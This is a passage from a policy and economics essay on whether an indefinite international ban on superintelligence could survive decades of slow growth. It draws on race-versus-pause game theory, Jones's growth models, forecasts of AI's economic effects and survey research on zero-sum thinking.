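| Zero growth, high appetite for debt | 0.66% | 2.44% |

Part of the difference comes from the threshold. An economy that normally grows by 2% a year counts as in crisis only if its growth falls five points below average, while a stagnant one needs a fall of only three. The comparison is still fair for political purposes, because people lose their jobs when output actually falls. The crises are also suspiciously rare. Even the worst scenario averages less than one crisis year per century, whereas many rich countries lost more than 3% of their output in both 2009 and 2020.

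The stagnant economies also had higher inflation. If wages rise by 3% and productivity by 2%, prices rise by about 1%, but without productivity growth they rise by the full 3%. Large, old firms dominated their markets, and savings were less equal among households. Workers as a group gained relative to the owners of firms, but the gaps between workers widened, and Friedman thinks people notice those gaps most.

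This evidence weakens the claim that stagnation must wreck an economy, but it is little evidence of whether stagnation would wreck a government. Households in the 2025 model can look for work when they lose a job, but they cannot vote, strike or blame immigrants. Neither model includes a government, which could soften slumps or make them worse, and the 2017 model assumes that somebody always buys whatever firms produce. The simulations run for 100 or 250 years, which is long enough to be relevant to an indefinite ban, but the simulated people follow the same rules throughout. The models therefore cannot show what people would want after ten generations without growth, which is the main thing we need to know to judge whether a ban could last.

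Leaving out foreign countries matters less for a worldwide ban than it would for a single country giving up growth. Barrett worries that money would leave a country without growth for one that is still growing. If every state kept the ban, that money would have few places to go, but if one state broke it, investors everywhere would want to put their money there.

Stagnation would affect countries differently. Rich countries that give up growth without new rules for trade and finance can set off crises of debt, inflation and unemployment in poorer ones, according to the description on Tim Jackson's website of a June 2026 paper he wrote with Dario Leoni and Andrew Jackson. Avoiding these crises takes financial transfers and cooperation between governments. Few poor countries could build superintelligence, but a ban needs their help to stop compute from moving to places nobody inspects.

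Kallis and colleagues admit that the field knows little about the politics of a post-growth transition and call geopolitics a blind spot. They cite surveys in which most Europeans favour post-growth ideas, but also research on the German parliament, where members' private doubts about growth hardly changed what parliament did, because growth is a convenient way to avoid fights over distribution.

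### When keeping the ban pays

Governments might tolerate considerable stagnation if they thought breaking the ban would be worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) rejects the common view that each state does best by racing to superintelligence whatever its rivals do. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which released the October 2025 statement.

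Their game has two players, a state that leads in AI and a state that lags. Each chooses to race or to pause. A state that reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1. The other state scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, both states score −C, whoever built the system. Racing makes a state more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. The researchers base that figure on surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses runs no such risk.

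Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one secretly races, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, made up of a 70% chance of winning safely and a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore adds about 20 percentage points to its chance of a safe win and 12 points to its risk of catastrophe. This is worthwhile only if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of supremacy, is below about 1.6.

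If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and C must exceed 8.9 before pausing is still the better choice. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues give produce these thresholds for C in other cases:

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
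|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but more uncertainty about superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State far behind, with a 10% chance if both pause | 3.7 | 16.8 |

The last row describes the hardest case. A leader with a 90% chance of winning has little to gain from cutting corners, so it pauses readily, but its rival can win only by racing. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the rival races.

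However, a "pause" in this game differs from a ban because one state still carefully builds superintelligence when both pause. The reward for cooperation is an even chance of safe supremacy, which an indefinite ban would never offer.

The game can be adapted to a ban by adding v, the value a government puts on life under the ban, on a scale where safe supremacy is 1 and domination by a rival is 0. If every other state keeps the ban, a lone violator that succeeds and escapes punishment can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. It is better off complying if C is more than (0.85 − v)/0.15. This threshold is about 2.3 for a government that puts v at 0.5, and rises to about 3.7 if stagnation lowers v to 0.3. A government that puts C at 10 would keep the ban even if it thought life under the ban was no better than domination by a rival (v = 0).

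Stagnation matters a great deal to governments that see uncontrolled superintelligence as a setback a few times worse than losing the race, but hardly at all to governments that see it as the end of their country. The case that a ban could last depends on every state able to build the technology holding the second view. Roussel and colleagues treat C, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, as an objective fact that both players know, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

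Suppose one of two evenly matched governments puts C at 1 and the other at 5. The first races. The second would have paused if the first had, but 5 is well below 8.9, so it races too, risking an outcome it considers five times as bad as victory would be good. Governments may also disagree about the odds. If a state thinks the risk of losing control is 5% instead of 15%, and racing gives it the same head start, it will pause only if C is at least 6.8. At a risk of 1%, C has to be at least 38. A leader who took human extinction seriously might well put C that high, since it isn't absurd to think everyone's death would be 38 times as bad as supremacy would be good. A leader who thought of the danger as a serious industrial accident would put C far lower.

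Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But the polls they cite are mainly American, and so was the executive order on AI safety that they count as political action. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows that government concern can also fall quickly.

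A successful ban might make governments less worried about AI. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that preventing AI accidents could make a ban less likely, because the public needs to see harm before it supports one. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this argument intuitively appealing. If it is right, it should also apply after a ban. Decades without an accident would leave each new government with less reason to put C at 10. The game cannot represent this change because the states play it only once. Roussel and colleagues suggest a version with many moves, in which they expect pausing to be rational until the gains from extra safety became smaller than the gains from overtaking the rival.

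### Bans that end

Much of the argument doesn't apply to a pause, which doesn't have to last for centuries. If the world lifts it after twenty or thirty years, most of the people who remember growth will still be alive, and they can look forward to its return. Their government can get advanced AI without breaking a treaty, by waiting or by helping to meet the condition for lifting the pause.

Temporary bans can be extended. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. The pause is still in force, though Norway never accepted it and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume whaling. Barnett's point about workers who fear for their jobs and the open-ended conditions in the October 2025 statement suggest that an AI pause could also drag on.

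Some pauses do end. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of that work resumed after a conference the next year agreed on safety rules. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017 once it had a review process. Both pauses were short, and researchers badly wanted them to end. The whaling pause lasted because much of the public came to oppose whaling itself. An AI pause could also last if people came to dislike the idea of superintelligence, even when experts called it safe.

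A better reply is that supporters of a pause with an end date have to win every renewal, whereas opponents of an indefinite ban have to organise a majority to repeal it or else cheat. A pause that came up for renewal every ten years, with an 80% chance of being renewed each time, would last fifty years on average and have about a 13% chance of reaching a century. If stagnation made voters angry, renewal would become less likely, and the pause would expire in public. Other states would then have notice, which they would not get if a desperate government built a secret data centre.

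This reply is weaker for a pause that ends on a condition rather than a date, because the pause's opponents have to prove that the condition has been met. It also does little to reassure people who support the ban because they fear extinction, since a pause that ends as promised has still failed if no one can control superintelligence by then.

Much therefore depends on whether safety research continues during a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a ban lasting decades could stall research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The public might stigmatise the research, or legislators might ban it, for fear that it would lead back to dangerous systems. But Sterri and Skjelbred also think the world could freeze AI capabilities while alignment research continues, and so eventually lift the ban safely. A treaty that made no provision for this research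 would be much more likely to become permanent by accident.

### Unrest over AI itself

A rapid AI boom might cause more unrest than stagnation would, and people would direct their anger at AI. The argument against a ban implicitly assumes that AI would instead make people richer and politics calmer.

Sterri and Skjelbred, philosophers who want a long-lasting ban, base their strategy on anger over job losses. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will lose their jobs before they can find or train for new ones. Others may not bother to retrain because they expect AI to take the next job as well. They could become as angry as the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in early nineteenth-century England, and this anger could drive trade unions and threatened small businesses to demand limits on AI. Unions also have experience of organising across borders, which a treaty would need. Sterri and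 Skjelbred think mass unemployment would be more persuasive than accidents, because companies can dismiss accidents as technical glitches.

The strategy works only if the job losses come fast. When displacement is gradual, new jobs appear, governments placate discontented workers with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that people who want a ban might do well to speed up automation for now and to oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They call this ethically dubious at the least, though less so than letting accidents happen. They also admit that the plan would require some people to encourage automation while others organised the backlash, and that it might fail if the public found out.

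The risks they list support their opponents' case. Mass unemployment could produce an authoritarian backlash, which would make international cooperation harder. It could also raise tensions between states and increase the risk of nuclear war. So anger about AI may bring down the kind of government that would sign a treaty before any treaty is signed.

*The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of American voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones. McGuire, who wrote it and is a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, largely because of lost jobs. But he neither expects nor wants a ban. He calls a "draconian pause" as politically unsustainable as the present lack of regulation, and recommends income support, retraining and taxes that share the gains. A government with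 a booming AI economy would have far more money for these policies than one with a stagnant economy. Post-growth economists trust governments to share a fixed income fairly, and if governments can do that, they should find it easier to share a growing one.

Support from workers might also produce a stricter ban than safety campaigners want. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine freezing AI at a level where it cannot threaten jobs any further. Such a ban would also cover systems far weaker than superintelligence, so it would give up more growth, which strengthens the stagnation argument.

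Fear for jobs might last longer than fear of extinction, though. Voters might forget the warnings about superintelligence, but a politician who proposed to build it would still have to tell them that machines would do their work. That would be a serious obstacle in a democracy with strong unions. It would matter much less to a dictatorship, or to any government that wanted superintelligence for its armed forces and kept the project secret.

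## How much growth a ban would cost

The replies above mostly accept that an AI ban would bring centuries of slow growth, and dispute what would follow. That premise is true only if growth would fade without advanced AI and advanced AI could revive it. Economists have a standard model for the first condition, but the highest forecasts of AI's effect on growth are hundreds of times the lowest.

### Where growth comes from

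In the standard model, income per person rises in the long run because people discover ideas, from new drugs to better ways of running a warehouse. Any number of people can use the same idea at the same time, and it takes no more scientists to find a vaccine formula for eight billion people than for eight million. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population finds more ideas because it has more researchers.

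Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, writes this as an equation:

growth rate of ideas = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

N is the number of people producing ideas, A is the stock of existing ideas, and α is a constant. λ is the return to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

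Growth can hold steady only if the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If the workforce grows at a rate n and ideas at a rate g, this requires λn = βg, so g = λn/β, where λ measures the returns to adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a workforce growing by 1% a year, ideas and income per person grow by about 0.33% a year. At that rate, income per person would take about two centuries to double.

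By the same formula, with β = 3, sustaining 2% growth requires the research workforce to grow by 6% a year, doubling every twelve years. Rich countries have been doing something like this. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rose substantially across a range of industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is a fall in research productivity of about 7% a year, according to a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), which describes a similar pattern in crop yields. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes Bloom, Jones and colleagues' figure for the whole American economy, where research productivity halves every 13 years.

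No population doubles every 13 years, so countries have kept growth going by putting a larger share of their people into research. They could continue for some time, since researchers are still well under 1% of the world's workers. But if research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, even a tenfold increase in research effort would sustain steady growth for only about 43 more years. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) hopes that some of the extra researchers will be talented people who were overlooked because China and India were poor or because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. That could help for decades, but it would be a one-time gain.

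### When the population shrinks

Long-run growth depends on whether the number of people producing ideas keeps rising, and that number may soon start to fall. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to hold steady. Jones's 2019 fertility figures were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. China's rate has since dropped to roughly 1.

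Jones simplifies by assuming that everybody produces ideas as they work, so N is the whole population. The table applies his equations, with λ = 1 and β = 3, to an economy that starts with 1% growth.

| Number of people producing ideas | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 200 years | Income after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 0.56% | 0.44% | 0.37% | 2.7 times the start |
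| Stays constant | 0.40% | 0.25% | 0.14% | 1.9 times |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.28% | 0.13% | 0.04% | 1.5 times |

Growth slows but never stops if the population stays constant, but if the population shrinks, income approaches a ceiling. Jones puts that ceiling at 60–90% above today's level if the population falls by 1% a year. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards level off while the population gradually disappears. The model assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it were lost at a constant rate, income would eventually fall.

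The argument against a ban depends on these growth rates. In the bottom row, growth reaches 0.2% within about 70 years. But β comes from a few decades of data, and the model assumes it holds for two centuries, though nobody knows what people will be researching then.

Governments might try to raise the birth rate. In Jones's main example, the best possible policy would make the population grow by 1.16% a year, and income per person would then rise by 0.43% a year forever. This is well below past American growth, partly because the model leaves out temporary gains such as those from better schooling. Even this growth rate is closer to stagnation than to the 2% that rich countries are used to.

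If a society waits until idea growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year, extra people add so little to the stock of knowledge that the model's welfare-maximising policy no longer keeps the population growing, and it too leads to the Empty Planet. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year and growth starts at 1%, the model reaches that point after about 240 years. A thirty-year pause would leave plenty of time to change course, but an indefinite ban could continue beyond it. A ban would still not stop governments from supporting families in the meantime.

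The model does not include an AI ban. Growth in it slows because birth rates are low and research gets harder, so a ban would cause stagnation only to the extent that AI would have prevented it. MacAskill expects stagnation for the same reasons and considers it a danger whether or not governments restrict AI.

In principle, AI could prevent it, because N in the equation doesn't have to count human beings. If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, the research workforce would grow as fast as companies could build data centres, and it could easily double every twelve years. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, works along these lines. It combines an ideas-based account of hardware and software research with the automation of ordinary work, and adds costs for expanding compute and other capital quickly. Users can change its main assumptions, including how far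 AI and human work depend on each other, which is what forecasters mostly disagree about.

### What AI might add

Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that take a worker an hour each. If a machine does two of them instantly, the project takes 98 hours instead of 100, so the worker finishes about 2% more projects. If it does 50, output doubles, and if it does 90, output rises tenfold. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so on this reasoning even an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

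Economists call the tasks that still need people weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth would accelerate only after AI had automated the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains would come later. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws that conclusion from Jones's work, although Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

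Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits. Damaging one link can do great harm, so somebody could attack the financial system or a virology lab with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. If he is right, the early years of AI offer modest gains and serious risks. That is a good case for a pause but not for an indefinite ban, which would eventually give up the large gains as well.

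Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for the same effect in American history. They found that machines' productivity at particular tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the main benefit of automation has come from handing work over to machines that keep improving. Their paper is a draft, and they warn that its numbers may change. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists take these bottlenecks seriously.

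People who work on AI tend to expect the bottlenecks to be overcome. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, one speaker says that the roadblocks people expect "don't seem to exist in practice so far". The participants forecast growth of 10% a year by 2035, which one joked that economists would find insanely high and AI researchers insanely low.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, goes much further. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he asks listeners to imagine an AI that matches a top human expert in basically every profession. The population of these AI workers would double once or twice a year, as fast as factories could produce chips and robots. They would at first be a small part of the economy, but once they outnumbered human workers, the whole economy would grow at nearly their rate. This scenario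 has no weak links because the AI can do everything, and most of the growth comes from the number of workers rather than from new ideas.

| Forecast | AI's effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, as Coey reports them | Output 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3 points a year |
| Median answer of economists, AI company staff and forecasters in a survey paper of March 2026 | American output grows 2.5% a year, against standard forecasts of 1.7–2.0% |
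| Experts in the same survey, if AI advances rapidly | About 4% a year |
| Studies from 2023 to 2025 that Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* compares | Around 1.5 points more productivity growth a year |
| The most extreme of Anthropic's own scenarios | Output 32% higher by 2030 |
| Speakers at Epoch AI | 10% a year by 2035 |
| Plan A, as 80,000 Hours describes it | About 85% a year in 2032 and 2033 |

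Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a commercial interest in large estimates. Some rows measure total output and others output per hour, but the estimates vary so widely that this difference matters little.

The effect of a ban depends heavily on which forecast in the table is right. Suppose that a century from now, growth without AI has faded to 0.1% a year. If AI would have added 0.3 points, the world would be growing at 0.4% without a ban and at 0.1% with one, and people would hardly notice the difference from one generation to the next. If AI would have permanently added 1.5 points, the world would be growing at 1.6% without a ban and stagnating with one. Voters could not observe the growth they had missed, so a politician could blame the ban for a slowdown that falling birth rates had caused.

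None of these forecasts covers the period the argument is about. Most stop by 2040, and a boost that lasts ten or twenty years does not show whether incomes will be rising in 2200. Only the weak-link forecast mentions the next century, as the time when the large gains may arrive. On that view, a ban would prevent little growth in its first few decades and perhaps a great deal later.

The explosive growth in these forecasts could not last for centuries. An economy that doubled every year would be about a billion times larger after thirty years, so shortages of energy and materials would have to end the boom within a generation or two. People would then be enormously rich, but their economy would have more or less stopped growing. If Friedman is right that people need rising incomes and not just high ones, stagnation would be a problem even without a ban.

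### What would remain legal

Barnett makes the boldest claim, that a ban could stop nearly all growth. He reasons that if AI that can replace human labour raises growth tenfold or more, as it does in simple growth models, it will drive most innovation and most improvement in living standards. Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth with one exception for AI, and he replies that this exception would cover most of both. He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880.

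Barnett's conclusion follows if growth rises tenfold. But a country that loses nine-tenths of a 20% growth rate would still grow at 2%, the rate in rich countries today. A ban would cause stagnation only if the part of the economy that didn't depend on AI were also stagnating. That claim comes from Jones's argument about population, not Barnett's about AI. The comparison with electricity also fits only a ban on using AI. The proposals described earlier mostly restrict the development of new systems, which is more like letting a country build unlimited power stations but only to designs from 1900.

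One commenter made a similar objection to Barnett. Even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, the commenter expected growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year, because companies would keep adapting AI to robots and other uses. The commenter thought current systems were already capable of taking over a fair amount of manual work, and that robots would do at least 10% of it by 2030. A sceptic in the same exchange was confident that robots would not reach that share by then, with or without a pause. The commenter offered no model for the 5% figure, which is double what most people in the March 2026 survey expected with AI still improving.

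Kokotajlo's guess about frozen AI is more modest. His group's Plan S, an alternative to Plan A, forbids new AI systems but allows companies to keep running the old ones and to build data centres for them. He expects this to bring a change on the scale of the internet over about two decades, as people build software and businesses around models they have barely explored. Semafor also expects a "years-long wave" of innovation and growth if frontier development stopped today. As the internet spread, American productivity growth was roughly a percentage point higher for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and then it fell back.

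Such a wave would pass because, in the ideas equation, a better tool raises α only once, and the ideas it helps to find make the next ones harder to find. Suppose that frozen AI makes every human researcher permanently twice as productive. In the table's middle row, where the population is constant, income after 200 years would be about 2.4 times the starting level instead of 1.9 times, but growth by then would be 0.15% a year instead of 0.14%. Only a growing N keeps growth going. A frozen AI could make N grow only if it could do research without people, in which case every new data centre would add researchers.

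How much a ban would slow growth depends on the level of AI it allows. A ban that covered only superintelligence could leave room for AI that does a human researcher's whole job. In Plan A, AI development halts at that level for several years, and growth is still so fast that governments use tradable limits on compute and robots to hold it to one doubling a year. Such a ban might fail for other reasons, but slow growth would not be one of them. By the later 2030s only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs, and every citizen receives a share of the money that the limits raise.

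The argument against a ban has a problem whether or not weak links keep limiting growth. If they do, AI adds little for decades, and a ban on it gives up little. If they don't, AI at the level of human experts should be enough to restore growth, and a ban on superintelligence allows it. A ban this narrow would cause stagnation only if growth depended on something that a superintelligence could do and any number of tireless expert-level systems could not. Such things may exist, and a very long ban would give them time to matter, but none of the forecasts depends on them.

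A ban on all frontier training would probably return long-run growth to the rate of population growth multiplied by λ/β. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, and an AI that could not do that would probably need people to run research in other fields too, so the supply of human researchers would still limit growth. Systems trained within the treaty's compute limits could improve a little as companies learned to use data better, but the treaty's restrictions on research would keep these gains small if they worked as intended.

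The think tank RAND has modelled a similar choice, comparing a Tool World, in which AI only assists people, with an Agent World, in which AI acts on its own and can replace workers completely. The results point to substantial economic incentives to develop autonomous AI. RAND assumes that developers make autonomous AI safe and deploy it successfully, and calls the result an upper bound. A supporter of a ban would object that this assumption leaves out the danger a ban is meant to prevent. Anyone who thinks the danger is manageable would still count the economic difference between the two worlds as the cost of a ban.

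AI that only assists people might still bring a good deal of growth. One scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes an economic boom in which humans stay involved in most tasks. In another, AI progress slows and widespread adoption brings only a modest economic boost, while many workers still lose their jobs. Neither scenario extends beyond 2030.

A ban that also restricted chips would slow growth the most. Frozen models are useful to the economy only if there is hardware to run them on, and the wave of growth Semafor describes depends on more data centres. The draft treaty would let companies use any number of AI chips in monitored facilities, but would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. That would inconvenience universities and small firms but leave most commercial use unaffected.

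A treaty that capped the number of chips, or shut down the factories that make them, would be far harsher. AI chips wear out or become uneconomic within several years, so the amount of AI in use would start to shrink within a decade. Robotics would also be held back, since developers produce much of their training data in simulations that need a lot of compute. The sceptic who answered the 5% forecast made this point, and noted that limiting the supply of chips is the most prominent form of pause that campaigners propose. Limiting chips is attractive because they are easier to count than ideas and a secret project would need them. But it would take away the growth that people expect from existing AI, and voters would notice that much sooner than they would notice missing out on the benefits of superintelligence.

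## Whether slow growth makes people less tolerant

Even if a ban held growth to about 0.2% a year, the argument would still depend on people turning on each other as a result. Friedman's evidence that they would is a set of historical episodes, and he lists exceptions himself. Economists have since usually found the same pattern in surveys covering dozens of countries and in more than a century of election results. But the effect is often small, and most of the data cover a few bad years rather than the decades of near-zero growth that a ban might bring.

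### Four statements about other people's gains

Foster based his theory of limited good on fieldwork in one Mexican village. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) tested it in the United States. Between October 2020 and July 2023, the four economists surveyed about 20,400 Americans online and asked how far they agreed with four statements. One was that an ethnic group generally gets richer only at other groups' expense. The other three were the same claim about non-citizens and citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes.

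Agreement with any one statement could reflect something else, such as dislike of immigrants or of the rich. But people who agreed with one tended to agree with the rest, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the four answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between people. They rescaled this sum to run from 0 for the least zero-sum person in the sample to 1 for the most. The four weights were similar, and a plain average gives almost identical results. The average American scored about 0.51.

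The sample resembles the US population in age, sex and race, but it is better educated. Chinoy and colleagues report in their appendix that 48% of respondents had a four-year degree, compared with 35% of Americans, and that about a quarter of the people who started the survey did not finish it. Less educated people tend to be more zero-sum, so Americans may be slightly more zero-sum on average than the sample.

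### What zero-sum voters want

People with high scores wanted tighter limits on immigration, as one would expect from Friedman's argument. They also wanted the government to redistribute more income and provide universal health care, and favoured affirmative action for women and Black Americans. They were more likely to call racism a problem in the United States.

All of this follows from the belief that one group gains at another's expense. Someone who thinks the rich got rich at the expense of the poor will want the government to redistribute some of their wealth, and someone who thinks immigrants gain at the expense of citizens will want fewer immigrants. The link to immigration was the weakest of those that Chinoy and colleagues tested. Among Americans with no recent immigrants in the family, people at the top of the zero-sum index scored 17 points higher on a 100-point scale of opposition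 to immigration than people at the bottom. When the researchers left the statement about non-citizens out of the index, the difference fell to 7 points.

The zero-sum index is not a good measure of intolerance. Black Americans scored higher than any other racial group. Democrats scored slightly higher than Republicans, and the most zero-sum quarter of Democrats voted for Donald Trump in 2016 at an unusually high rate. Zero-sum Republicans supported redistribution more than the rest of their party did. Voters in a country that became more zero-sum would probably want both closed borders and higher taxes on the rich, and no large American party offers exactly that combination.

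Voters in such a country might also favor an AI ban, since people who think in zero-sum terms should readily believe that superintelligence would enrich its owners at everyone else's expense. Nobody seems to have tested this yet. Stefanie Stantcheva, one of the four economists, did describe forthcoming work on zero-sum thinking and worries about AI in a 2026 podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *The Roots of our Zero-Sum Moment*.

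A less comforting result, reported in a footnote, is that zero-sum Americans were also more likely to want higher spending on national defence. Together with the belief that one country's gain in trade is another's loss, this attitude would tend to make voters receptive to a leader who said a rival was cheating on a treaty. Being receptive to that claim is very different from wanting to cheat first, and the survey had no questions about treaties.

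### Growing up in slow years

Young Americans think in much more zero-sum terms than old ones, and the difference tracks the economy each generation grew up in. Chinoy and colleagues looked at the incomes of the poorer half of the population during each generation's first twenty years. By their figures, those incomes grew by 12% to 88% a decade before 1970. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise.

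Data from a single country, though, can't show whether people think in zero-sum terms because they are young or because they grew up in slow years. Countries boomed and stalled at different times, so comparing them allows a better test. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, asks people to place themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that people can get rich only at the expense of others and the view that wealth can grow enough for everybody. About 192,000 people in 72 countries answered, and the researchers could match 91,029 of them to the average yearly growth in national income per person during their first twenty years.

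People who had seen more growth thought in less zero-sum terms, after controlling for age, sex, year of birth, and country. The slope was −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference is tiny, because an extra percentage point of growth every year for twenty years goes with a score only 0.0037 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone raised at 0.2% growth instead of 2% would score about 0.007 higher, which is 0.06 of a point on the original ten-point scale.

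The other influences that the researchers measured in the United States are far larger:

| Comparison | Difference in zero-sum score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Raised at 0.2% growth instead of 2% (international question) | +0.007 |
| Family rose one step in the income ranking since the great-grandparents | −0.022 |
| Respondent is an immigrant | −0.044 |
| Respondent is Black rather than White | +0.048 |
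| Respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.083 |

The first row uses a different question from the others, and the two measures are only loosely related. Among the 8,801 American respondents who were asked the international question, its correlation with the four-part index was 0.18. Still, the gap is wide. If the American link between zero-sum thinking and immigration held everywhere, a childhood at 0.2% growth would raise opposition to immigration by about a tenth of a point out of 100. Even an effect ten times as large would be only about one point.

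The estimate may be too low. It uses growth in the country where people lived when they answered the survey, which for migrants is the wrong country. National growth is also a poor guide to what most families experienced. In The New Bazaar interview, Stantcheva said that growth among the bottom half of the population predicts zero-sum thinking much better, because people need to see many others doing well, not just a select few.

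A more serious problem is that the method compares generations within the same country at the same time, so it would not detect resentment that a stagnant economy caused equally in old and young. Under a ban lasting centuries, everyone alive would have grown up with slow growth, and the comparison that produced the slope of −0.372 would no longer be possible.

Even so, this part of the evidence is closest to stagnation as defined here. Twenty years of weak growth shapes what a person regards as normal. Stantcheva also said that in poorer countries, where recent decades have mostly been better than earlier ones, the young are less zero-sum than the old. That reversal is hard to explain if young people are more zero-sum by nature.

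### Families that moved up

People in the same American survey rated their household's income against that of other families, from far below average to far above it. They then did the same for the households in which they, their father and their father's father had grown up, so the answers cover four generations.

Each step up the five-point scale between one generation and the next went with a lower zero-sum score, by 0.022 for a rise from parents to respondent, 0.024 for a rise in the generation before, and 0.018 for the one before that. A weakness of this measure is that it relies on memory. A third of respondents could not place their grandfather's family at all, and zero-sum people might remember their family history more gloomily. But Chinoy and colleagues got a similar result when they measured mobility by family members' jobs.

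This is about families' income rank, so it isn't further evidence that growth matters. One family can move up only if another moves down. If everyone's income doubled, no family would move up. Families could still change places if incomes stagnated.

Families that had moved down were no more zero-sum in their thinking than families that had stayed put. Almost the whole relationship came from families that had moved up, which were less zero-sum, and the researchers do not know why. If the relationship is causal, a stagnant society in which families often changed places would be less zero-sum than an equally stagnant one in which everyone stayed where they were born. Governments under a ban could then reduce zero-sum thinking by using good state schools and inheritance taxes to increase mobility. But the relationship may not be causal, because families with an optimistic outlook might both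 move up more often and pass that outlook on to their children.

### Friedman's theory in 84 countries

Friedman's claim was about generosity as well as rivalry, and the economists Lewis Davis and Matthew Knauss tested the generosity part in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth: An Empirical Investigation* (2013). They used another World Values Survey question, on whether people should do more to provide for themselves or the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Averaging the answers for each country and survey gave them 154 observations from 84 countries between 1989 and 2007.

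Davis and Knauss found that a country's growth rate made no significant difference to support for government provision, whether they measured growth over one year, five years or ten. Support was higher when growth had recently sped up and lower when it had slowed down. If growth was one percentage point above its average for the previous five years, support was about 0.035 points higher on the ten-point scale. Similarly, the level of inequality did not matter, but support dropped when inequality rose above the country's own long-run average.

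It matters a great deal to the argument against a ban whether people respond to the rate of growth or to changes in it. Suppose growth fell overnight from 2% to 0.2% and stayed there. By these estimates, support for government provision would drop by about 0.06 points in the first year, then recover as the old growth rate passed out of the five-year average. By the sixth year the effect would be gone. If growth instead faded gradually from 1% to 0.2% over seventy years, the effect in a typical year would be about a thousandth of a point. Davis and Knauss point out that, likewise, a permanent rise in growth would make people more generous only for a while, and that growth would have to accelerate forever to keep them that way.

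The result is fragile, though. Among the richer countries, which are the ones that could build superintelligence, the change in growth had no significant effect. Inequality mattered more there. A rise of four points on the Gini index, a scale of inequality from 0 to 100, went with a fall of about 0.45 points in support for provision. The change in growth also lost its significance when the researchers compared each country only with itself, which is unsurprising because 37 of the 84 countries appear in the data only once. The inequality result for the whole sample disappeared when they allowed for region or religion. The researchers say they cannot claim to have found a cause.

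If inequality is what makes rich countries less generous, an AI boom that widened the gap between rich and poor might reduce public generosity more than stagnation would.

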